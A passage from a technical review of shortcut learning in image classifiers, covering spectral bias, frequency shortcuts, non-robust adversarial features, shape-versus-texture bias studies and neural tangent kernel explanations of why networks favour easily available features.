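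A separate score for availability would also be useful. The kernel-based score of Lim and colleagues rose when they enlarged a patch in MNIST images from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, so it responds to at least one of the properties in question. Its results for unaltered Waterbirds are less convincing. Their "shortcut label" counted only waterbirds over water as waterbirds, so it differed from the true label on just 56 of the 4,795 training images. Each measurement used a sample of 500 images, which would contain about six of these. After 1,000 training steps, the shortcut label's score was higher than the true label's by an average of 0.0153, with a listed spread of 0.045 over five runs. The score also tends to rise with the number of images that share a pattern, so it does not fully separate availability from predictivity.

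The simplest way around the problem would be to use a reversible alteration. For example, reducing a background's contrast to a tenth moves every pixel closer to the average grey but loses no information if the computer stores the values precisely enough. Any grain in the photograph shrinks by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. This would correspond to lowering the amplification in Hermann and colleagues' generator. If the bird stayed at full contrast and networks relied less on the faint backgrounds, lost information could not be the reason.

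## Which spatial frequencies do networks use, and how easily are they disturbed?

Networks relied less on bird backgrounds when the fine detail was removed, so they must have been using some of that detail. This is compatible with the well-known finding that neural networks learn low frequencies first, because "frequency" has a different meaning in that finding.

### Frequency in the image and in the function

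Spatial frequency describes the content of an image, from broad patches (low) to fine detail (high). The frequency of the function a network computes describes how fast its output varies as the image changes. If we slowly fade one photograph into another and plot the network's score for "waterbird" along the way, a low-frequency function gives a gentle curve, and a high-frequency function gives one that rises and falls many times.

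A network can compute a low-frequency or high-frequency function of either coarse or fine image content. For example, it might score pictures by the strength of their fine stripes. The stripes have a high spatial frequency, but the score rises steadily as they get stronger, so the function has a low frequency. A rule whose label alternates across seven bands of average brightness is a high-frequency function, even though average brightness has the lowest possible spatial frequency.

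### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit low-frequency functions first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made by adding ten waves:

λ(z) = A₁ sin(2πk₁z + φ₁) + … + A₁₀ sin(2πk₁₀z + φ₁₀)

The input z is a single number between 0 and 1, and the frequencies k run from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Hermann and colleagues amplified a feature of the input, whereas the stronger waves here are part of the output the network has to produce, so this result does not contradict theirs.

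One explanation is that high-frequency waves have steep slopes. The sizes of a network's weights limit how steep its function can be, and gradient descent increases those sizes only gradually. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) uses a theory of very wide, shallow networks to derive that the time to learn a one-dimensional function is proportional to the square of its frequency. A wave of frequency 50 would therefore take about 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5.

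In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) looked for the effect in image classifiers by blending pairs of test images in varying proportions and tracking how the network's output changed. As training on CIFAR-10 progressed, the output changed more smoothly between images of the same class and more sharply between images of different classes.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested how the two kinds of frequency interact by adding a wave to the training labels that depended on how strongly each image contained a chosen pattern of stripes. The networks learned the wave most readily when the stripes were broad. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the convolutional design and the photographs, in which broad variation is much stronger than fine variation. If the photographs are the cause, a dataset with distinctive fine detail could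 produce the opposite preference.

### Learning the most distinctive band first

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) divided the spatial frequencies of 32 by 32 pixel images into four bands and built four such datasets, each with one class confined to a single band. The dataset for the highest band had the following classes.

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
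|---|---|
| C0 | The three lower bands, plus a special diagonal pattern |
| C1 | The three lower bands |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | The highest band only |

A ResNet-18 learned C3 first in all four datasets, whether C3's frequency band was the lowest, the highest or in between. It learned C0, which had a special pattern, next. Wang and colleagues conclude that the most distinctive frequencies determine what a network learns first.

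The result shows that networks do not always learn classes with low-frequency content first. It is weaker evidence that the network learned high frequencies first, because C3 in the table is also the only class with no low-frequency content, so a network could recognise it by the absence of broad patches. Distinctiveness also combines availability with predictivity, since a band that sets one class apart reliably predicts that class.

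For photographs, the researchers compared the average strength of each frequency across ten ImageNet classes. Zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds had weak ones across almost the whole range. Early in training, the network's "zebra" labels were correct more often than its labels for most other classes, and it found a larger share of the hummingbirds than of most other classes. The hummingbird result is less convincing on its own, because a network that labels too many images "hummingbird" will also find most of the hummingbirds.

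### Finding a frequency shortcut

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to assign a particular class. To find one for zebras, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the zebra images and recorded how much the loss rose. They then filtered every test image to keep only the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect. If the network still recognises zebras and also labels other animals and objects "zebra", those frequencies are probably acting as a shortcut.

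The table gives results for a ResNet-18, with each row using the frequencies selected for that class.

| Class | Recognised in full images | Recognised in filtered images | Other filtered images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |

The researchers identified shortcuts for zebras and container ships. The frequencies in the zebra shortcut carry the stripes, but those in other shortcuts can carry shape. When the researchers trained the network on images with altered textures, it developed a shortcut for Siamese cats instead. It then recognised 98% of the filtered images of Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of the other filtered images as Siamese cats.

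They also report that shortcuts transfer between networks. They gave ViT-B, an image transformer, pictures filtered with the frequencies selected for the texture-trained ResNet-18. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. But the ResNet-18 had recognised only 6% of the container ships in those filtered images, so the result for ships cannot show that the two networks shared a shortcut.

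Shortcuts can help or harm on a new test set, depending on which features the new images retain. Wang and colleagues collected cartoons, sketches, sculptures and other renderings of ten related classes, replacing zebras with horses and container ships with fishing vessels. They counted "zebra" as the right answer for a horse. The ordinary ResNet-18 gave the expected answer for 43% of fishing vessels but only 3% of horses, compared with an average of 37%. The horse result is consistent with the network relying on stripes, although it is reasonable not to call a horse a zebra.

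### Frequency shortcuts in full ImageNet models

Testing frequencies one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and it would take about a year of computing for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, three of the same researchers (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) replaced this method with a search that takes about nine days. The search tries many random selections of 60% of the frequencies, keeps the selections that best preserve a class, and repeats the process on the frequencies that remain. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left.

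They count a class as affected by a shortcut if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its filtered images. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes meet this criterion at three thresholds. CCT is a compact transformer with convolutional layers.

| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% recognised | More than 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
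| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |

Strong shortcuts were rare, but weak ones were common in every network. For ResNet-18, only the class "window screen" passed the 90% threshold. The network recognised 94% of the filtered screens but only 66% of the full images. Other content in the full images may have misled it, or filtering may have left a grid-like artefact that might make any picture look like a screen. Unlike the 2023 test, this one does not count how often images from other classes receive the same label.

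Classes with shortcuts did better than the rest on ordinary and corrupted photographs, where much of the texture remains, but worse on artistic renderings. CCT had the most shortcut classes and was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, at 57.7% against 48.9%, although the two were almost equal on ordinary ones. A network that uses a small set of frequencies can therefore still use other features. One weakness of the comparison between classes is that an easy class is more likely to be recognised after filtering, and may do better on new photographs for the same reason.

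### Which tasks benefit from a preference for broad patterns?

Chang and colleagues measure simplicity bias in CLIP by dividing its sensitivity to broad patterns (the bottom quarter of the frequency range) by its sensitivity to fine detail (the top fifth). This ratio connects the two meanings of frequency. To measure sensitivity to a band, they take two images from different classes and gradually blend that band from the second into the first, leaving the other bands unchanged. The more the network's score changes for a given change in the image, the more sensitive it is to that band. The ratio is only an indirect measure of how simple a function is, because the stripe-scoring network above would have a small ratio even though its rule is simple.

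The researchers smoothed the activation functions to strengthen the bias, then trained the models further on each task. In the ResNet-50 version, moderate or strong smoothing helped most tasks but made one kind of attack more effective.

| Task | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Smoothing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of it, accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% | Strong |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy | 79.7% | 81.3% | Moderate |
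| Wildlife camera images, F1 score | 34.9% | 36.6% | Slight |
| CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient-based attack, accuracy | 41.2% | 26.6% | Strong |

Chang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's tiny images hold most of their information in broad patterns, while wildlife photographs require more detail. The wildlife score improved only on images from cameras like those in the training data, rising from 42.5% to 46.2%. On images from new conditions, it fell slightly, from 27.4% to 27.0%. The wildlife result is therefore poor evidence that a stronger bias helps a model in unfamiliar conditions.

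The paper also contradicts itself about whether ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 has the stronger bias. Judging by its figures, the order depends on training, so a network's design alone evidently does not determine its preference for broad patterns. Before further training, dividing the average sensitivities gives ratios of about 0.47 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for ResNet-101. After training on CIFAR-10, the reported ratios are 1.59 and 0.57.

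### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The attack in the table changes each pixel by less than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is difficult to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such attacks work because networks use real patterns that people do not notice. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

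average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

A feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose photographs of water are one brightness level lighter than average on a fixed half of their 10,000 pixels and one level darker on the other half. Photographs of land have the reverse pattern. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 20 levels, so a single pixel barely helps to tell water from land. But averaging the evidence from all the pixels reduces this variation to 0.2 levels, which makes the pattern enough to classify more than 99.99% of photographs correctly. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing every pixel by two levels.

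### The relabelling experiment

To test whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each image in the CIFAR-10 training set so that a trained network misclassified it, then labelled the image with the network's wrong answer. For example, a picture the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

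| How they chose the new label | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| No alteration or relabelling | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Because the labels were random, the visible animal was almost useless during training, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. Visible features can still leak a little information, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

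The fixed rule is a harder test and works much like a cue conflict. If every dog is labelled "cat", the visible dog predicts the training label perfectly. A network that learned only from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy means that the network often relied on the faint patterns even though the visible features were obvious and perfectly predictive, so those patterns were highly available to it.

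### How well has the account held up?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule. But they argue that some attacks exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data. To separate the two, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the attack probably relies on a pattern that all of them learned. If the copies barely respond, the researchers call the altered image an adversarial bug.

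The mixture depended on the size of the change. With changes of up to 3 brightness levels, about 40% of successful attacks on a ResNet-50 barely affected the copies. At 8 levels, only 0.2% did. The researchers also altered images to fool one network but not its copies, then used them for the relabelling experiment. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with a fixed rule, both close to guessing. Non-robust features therefore explain many attacks, but not all.

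Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the faint patterns are. They trained networks in several ways on datasets that contained only non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with the original images. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, reached only 7.4%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached 14.1%. With robust features, all three methods reached at least 77%.

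Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. However, they extracted the patterns from networks trained with labels, so the other methods may have fragile patterns of their own. The extracted patterns still helped the label-trained network classify ordinary test images, so they remained predictive, but they were much less available to the other methods.

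### Disturbance during training and after it

Noise in the training images can make a network rely less on a feature, as it did with the blue circles of varying hue and the noisy bird backgrounds. An attacker changes images only after training, so a network can still learn to rely on patterns that an invisible change would reverse. These patterns can be consistent throughout the training images, and ordinary training does not discourage the use of features that are easy to alter.

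The kind of disturbance matters too. In the made-up example, random noise with a standard deviation of two levels per pixel would mostly cancel out, shifting the average by about 0.02 levels. An attacker who chooses the direction of each pixel's change can shift the average by two levels, 100 times as much. Much stronger random noise during training, with a standard deviation of 74 levels, would lower the pattern's accuracy to about 90%, giving the network a reason to rely on the pattern less.

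Adversarial training combines the two kinds of disturbance by attacking the images while the network learns. An attack of more than one brightness level would make the faint pattern point to the wrong label throughout training, so relying on the pattern would raise the loss. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest change needed to alter the features that networks had learned from CIFAR-10. It averaged about 3 brightness levels after ordinary training and 13 after adversarial training.

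Removing fragile patterns from the data has worked less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set around the features that an adversarially trained network used, hoping that ordinary training on it would produce a robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of 3 levels, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8 levels, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The new network still relied on fragile patterns, perhaps because features that people can see also contain many that they cannot.

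Available features are not always fragile. The single bright pixel that networks used instead of whole digits would survive a change of 8 levels, although an attacker who could change one pixel freely could remove it. In MNIST-CIFAR, networks kept using the digits even after adversarial training. In the ImageNet study by Wang and colleagues, classes with frequency shortcuts held up better than other classes under a simple one-step attack. The researchers suggest that small changes hardly alter the textures that networks use to recognise those classes.

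## Does texture win because it fills more of the image?

The best-known evidence that networks favour texture comes from pictures such as a cat with elephant skin, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. When researchers remove the texture from the background, a ResNet-50 that had classified most of the pictures by texture classifies most of them by shape. The area of the texture therefore explains much of the original result. It doesn't explain why networks learn textures, and researchers still disagree about whether networks need texture or shape more in ordinary photographs.

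### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and Michaelis started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car, clock and elephant. For most animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For objects without a distinctive surface, they used pictures of many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

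They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's filters respond in the same places as they do to the object picture, and the same filters tend to respond together as for the texture picture. The method averages the texture match over all positions, so the texture spreads across the white background as well as the object. This produced 1,280 images, 1,200 of which combined an object and a texture from different categories.

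Ten people and the four networks, all trained on ImageNet, then classified the images. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape.

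The human score may be inflated. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suggests that the icons people clicked on could have steered them towards shape, because the icons showed the outlines of objects. Geirhos and Michaelis told another ten people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, and those people still often chose the shape. But they clicked on the same icons, so their choices don't rule out the icons' influence.

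People may also have had trouble identifying the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both cues in these images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Someone who sees a cat but can't identify the texture covering it is likely to answer "cat".

### Taking the texture out of the background

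In experiments with drawn features, networks relied more on whichever feature covered more pixels. Wolff and Wolff suspected that the same was true of the cue-conflict images, and tested this on a standard ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by changing the images but not the network. They covered the texture outside the object with white, and in further versions they shrank the masked object or placed it in front of a landscape.

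The first two columns below are theirs. Multiplying them out gives the last two, which show how often the network chose each cue across all the images.

| Image | Shape bias | Answers that matched either cue | Shape answers, of all images | Texture answers, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape background | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
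| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

Masking the background tripled the number of shape answers and more than halved the texture answers. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the background texture, the preference for texture rose roughly linearly. The weights never changed, so the original score of 21.4% cannot be a fixed property of the network.

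However, masking also makes the outline stand out against plain white, in addition to removing texture. The landscape version helps to separate these effects because it removes the background texture without leaving a blank surround. Shape bias in this version was 11 points lower than with white but 34 points higher than in the original images, so the clean outline probably accounts for only part of the change.

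Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of shrinking with geometry. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its surface, so the texture loses more pixels than the shape does. In the table, texture answers fell by 15 points between full size and half size, while shape answers rose by only 6. The rest of the lost texture answers went to neither cue, possibly because shrinking also made the pattern too fine for the network to recognise.

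At 25% size the shape bias is the highest in the table, but the network gave fewer shape answers than at 50%. Its answers matched neither shape nor texture in more than half of the images. The shape bias rose only because texture answers fell faster than shape answers.

Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about the score in general. A network whose predictions match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also tested convolutional networks with all the ImageNet labels instead of just the 16 categories. On average, the predictions matched the shape in 4% of the original cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither.

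### Fading the background in six steps

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background texture to white in six steps and tested more kinds of network. They borrowed their method from research on children, who from about the age of two tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. In that research, a child sees an object, hears its name, and then decides which of two others has the same name.

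Each trial for a network used an anchor image, a second image with the anchor's shape and a third with its texture. The researchers recorded the network's activity just before its final layer and checked which of the other two images produced activity more similar to the anchor's. They ran 28 trials for each of 1,200 anchors, or 33,600 trials at each step.

Every model chose shape more often as the background faded to white. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels went from choosing shape 2% of the time to slightly more than half the time. Two vision transformers, one of them from CLIP, reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100%. Their preferences still differed widely on the same white background.

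Part of the rise could come from overlap, because the anchor and the shape match had the same outline in the same place. Even untrained ResNet-50s strongly favoured shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. All the models still chose shape more often than texture, at every size from 20% to 100% of the original.

They then built unfamiliar objects from 16 simple shapes and 16 textures. The untrained ResNet-50s chose at about chance level when the objects' positions varied, which makes this version a better baseline. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape more often than the untrained ones did. Even with no texture outside the object, most models chose shape less often as the objects grew, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes.

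These trials compare a network's representations rather than its answers. Tartaglini and colleagues partly address this limitation by repeating the fading experiment with ordinary classification, using the networks trained with labels, and they found much the same pattern.

### Textures confined to a silhouette

The area that texture covers can't fully explain why networks prefer it. In a control experiment, Geirhos and Michaelis cut texture pictures to the outline of an object, so that no texture lay outside it. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly.

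Wolff and Wolff point out that a filled silhouette lacks the object's internal features as well as the background. A cat made by style transfer still has traces of eyes, ears and legs inside its outline, whereas a cat silhouette filled with elephant skin has none. Tartaglini and colleagues add that the filling may contain recognisable shapes from the other category, such as whole bottles when the texture comes from a crowd of bottles. The two kinds of image therefore differ in how much shape they contain as well as in where the texture lies, so the choice between them can shift the result toward either shape or texture.

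### Why a change to the test images is limited evidence

Wolff and Wolff changed only the test images, whereas the availability hypothesis concerns what a network learns in training. In the ImageNet training photographs, an elephant's skin covers the elephant and not the sky behind it. The extra texture in the cue-conflict images can make the network classify them as elephants more often, but it can't explain why the network learned to recognise elephant skin.

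Predictivity may be part of that reason. Geirhos and Michaelis tested BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches without using the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct ImageNet label was among the top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small local patterns therefore predict ImageNet labels well, and a network could learn to use them even without a bias towards available features.

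The experiments with drawn features and resized birds tested how size affects learning, because the researchers trained new networks on the altered images. None of the cue-conflict studies trained networks on photographs altered to change how much of the image the texture fills.

### Preference and need

A network that can recognise an elephant from either its skin or its outline loses no accuracy when one of them is hidden, so it doesn't need either one in particular. But when it is shown a cat with elephant skin, it must still choose one label, and it might always choose the one that matches the skin. A cue-conflict test measures this preference. To measure how much a network needs a cue, researchers remove that cue from ordinary images and see how much accuracy drops.

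A network's preference between features is the relevant measure for a gull in front of a forest, where both features are present and point to different classes. In an out-of-focus photograph, one kind of information is missing and nothing contradicts the rest, so how much the network needs that information is more relevant.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measures need by suppressing one cue at a time. The researchers chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They altered the photographs in four ways:

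- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people also took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written category names instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear". The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

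| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

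The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. A network that used only texture should have done well on the shuffled pieces, because the surface patterns inside them were intact. Most newer networks fell between the basic ResNet-50 and people, with CLIP the closest to people. MobileNetV3 did worse than the ResNet-50 on every test.

An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. If the top answer counts regardless of confidence, the basic ResNet-50's scores rise to 0.361 without local shape and 0.840 without texture, so removing local shape still lowers the score more.

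The pattern also held in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where disrupting local shape did more damage than suppressing texture. The exceptions included corn, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras, which all have distinctive repeated patterns.

Whether a network needs a cue is also a separate question from whether that cue is enough by itself. Kim and colleagues tested the second question by showing networks either white outlines on black or rearranged patches of an object's surface. They scored each answer by the network's ranking of the correct label, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. For a ResNet-50, texture contributed 0.49 of the combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images.

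However, the near-tie depends on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues chose ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score therefore compares the outlines of objects like hourglasses with the surfaces of objects like strawberries, and a different selection could shift it towards either shape or texture.

### Photographs, medical scans and satellite images

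The cue a network needs also depends on the kind of picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* used the same image alterations to test ResNet-50s trained on five sets of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images.

With photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most, while suppressing texture or colour reduced it only a little. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was those trained on a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. The networks for satellite images depended more on texture than the others did and also lost accuracy without colour.

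This comparison isn't quite even, because the photograph networks in the main results were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When the researchers trained photograph networks from random weights too, those networks were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than the pretrained ones, which narrows the gap between the domains.

A ploughed field or a residential district seen from above has no characteristic outline, and its repeated pattern is much of what defines it. For such labels, texture is closer to a core feature than to a shortcut, so relying on it is not necessarily a fault.

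### Are the suppressions equally strong?

The claim that networks need shape more than texture is based on comparing how much accuracy falls after shuffling, which disrupts shape, and after smoothing, which reduces texture. If shuffling destroys most of the shape while smoothing leaves half of the texture, accuracy could fall further after shuffling even in a network that uses both cues equally.

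The paper's measurements point to such an imbalance. At representative settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, averaged over two measures of fine variation. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape, according to two measures of how well edges match the original. The percentages aren't on a common scale, so equal values would not mean equal damage. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measures without making the object harder to recognise.

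That example comes from Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, who tried to put the alterations on one scale. They describe each image by a long list of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, without using a neural network. They then calculate how well those measurements separate the 16 categories:

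J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

The damage done by an alteration is

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape, each at many strengths. They then compared accuracy where the two did equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. On this evidence, the networks depend more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier ranking.

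Matching the damage may not be the only cause of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling and bilateral filtering that produced the earlier ranking. In a pilot test at one setting of each new alteration, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Researchers could isolate the effect of matching by applying the damage scale to the original shuffled and filtered images.

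Blur removes texture, but it also softens outlines. In the earlier paper's measurements, Gaussian blur preserved 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore come from damaged edges.

The damage scale depends on which measurements Jiang and colleagues chose, and a network may use information that those measurements miss. The researchers also fitted the scale to the same 800 images that they used for the comparison, after reducing each image to as many as 512 numbers. With so many numbers for so few images, some of the original separation between categories may be accidental. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, images and measurements they used.

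### Does a fragment of an object count as shape?

Some of the disagreement is about what "shape" means. Cutting a photograph into nine pieces destroys the overall outline, yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. It failed only when the pieces were about 37 pixels across, small enough to cut through ears and wheels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* describes this as reliance on local shape. Someone who uses "shape" to mean only the whole outline could cite the same figures as evidence that the network barely uses shape.

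Kayyam (2026) takes the second view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, compares conflict and suppression on simple, controlled images. It reports that standard convolutional networks favour texture over global shape when the two conflict, and that apparent shape bias usually comes from local fragments. Kayyam concludes that the networks' design causes the texture bias, and that more data or altered training images will not remove it.

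Other results suggest that conclusion is too strong. Geirhos and Michaelis raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% without changing the network's design. They trained it on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made local texture useless for predicting the label. Kayyam could reply that the retrained network uses larger fragments instead of whole outlines, and the shape-bias score cannot distinguish between the two.

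Results from BagNets suggest that a network's architecture does not force it to fail on small pieces either. Using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, slightly smaller than the shuffled pieces, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five answers for 86.4% of photographs. Patches of that size evidently contain most of the information needed, but the basic ResNet-50 could not use it once the pieces were out of order. The comparison is imperfect because a BagNet takes overlapping patches from an intact photograph, while shuffling cuts some ears and wheels in half and creates false edges where the pieces meet.

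## Why would training favour available features?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the loss. A feature that strongly affects the input, such as a wide expanse of blue, also strongly affects the gradient, so the network's output comes to depend on it sooner. For very wide networks, researchers can derive the learning speed exactly. It is harder to explain why a network would keep favouring the feature it learned first, since further training gives it time to learn the slower one too.

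### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one picture also changes the network's output for other pictures, because all of them pass through the same weights. The neural tangent kernel measures the size of this effect for any two pictures x and x′:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output, and ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change with a slight change to each weight alone. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If K is large, a step that raises the output for one picture also raises the output for the other.

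In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. In a very wide one, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, so no single weight has to move far and the kernel stays almost constant. Learning then becomes much easier to describe. As Lim and colleagues set out, the network's output splits into patterns known as eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction assigns a number to every picture in such a way that applying the kernel only rescales those numbers. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. If the network trains on squared error, the share of a pattern that it has yet to learn after time t is

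e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and learning one pattern does not speed up or slow down another.

### A feature amplified eight times

Suppose the correct output is the sum of two unrelated features, each equal to +1 or −1, and a linear model receives the first feature multiplied by 8 and the second unchanged. The scaling makes the gradient for the first weight 8 times as large, and it also makes any change in that weight affect the output 8 times as much. The first feature's eigenvalue is therefore 8 × 8 = 64 times the second's.

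When the model has learned 10% of the second feature, the unlearned share is 0.9. The unlearned share of the first feature is 0.9^64, or about 0.001, so the model has learned 99.9% of it. If training stopped here, the model would rely almost entirely on the amplified feature. But if training ran about 44 times as long, the model would also learn 99% of the second feature, and the early difference would hardly matter.

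The outcome changes if both features always match the label, because they then form a single pattern. If both weights start at zero, the amplified feature's weight grows 8 times as fast as the other and multiplies an input 8 times as large, so the amplified feature supplies 64/65 of the output. When the two features later conflict, the model follows the amplified one. Further training would not change this, because the model already fits the training data with zero error.

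Most datasets fall between these cases. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the bird, but it doesn't in 5% of the training pictures, and training on those can reduce the network's early reliance on the background.

### Four theorems about linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study how amplification affects networks with two layers. Their theorems use the same two features as their data generator, with amplifications α_s and α_c and means μ_s and μ_c for the shortcut and core features. The quantity

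L = α_s²μ_s² + α_c²μ_c²

is the combined squared strength of the two signals.

According to the first theorem, the kernel of a linear network has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue. This pattern is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its eigenvalue is L.

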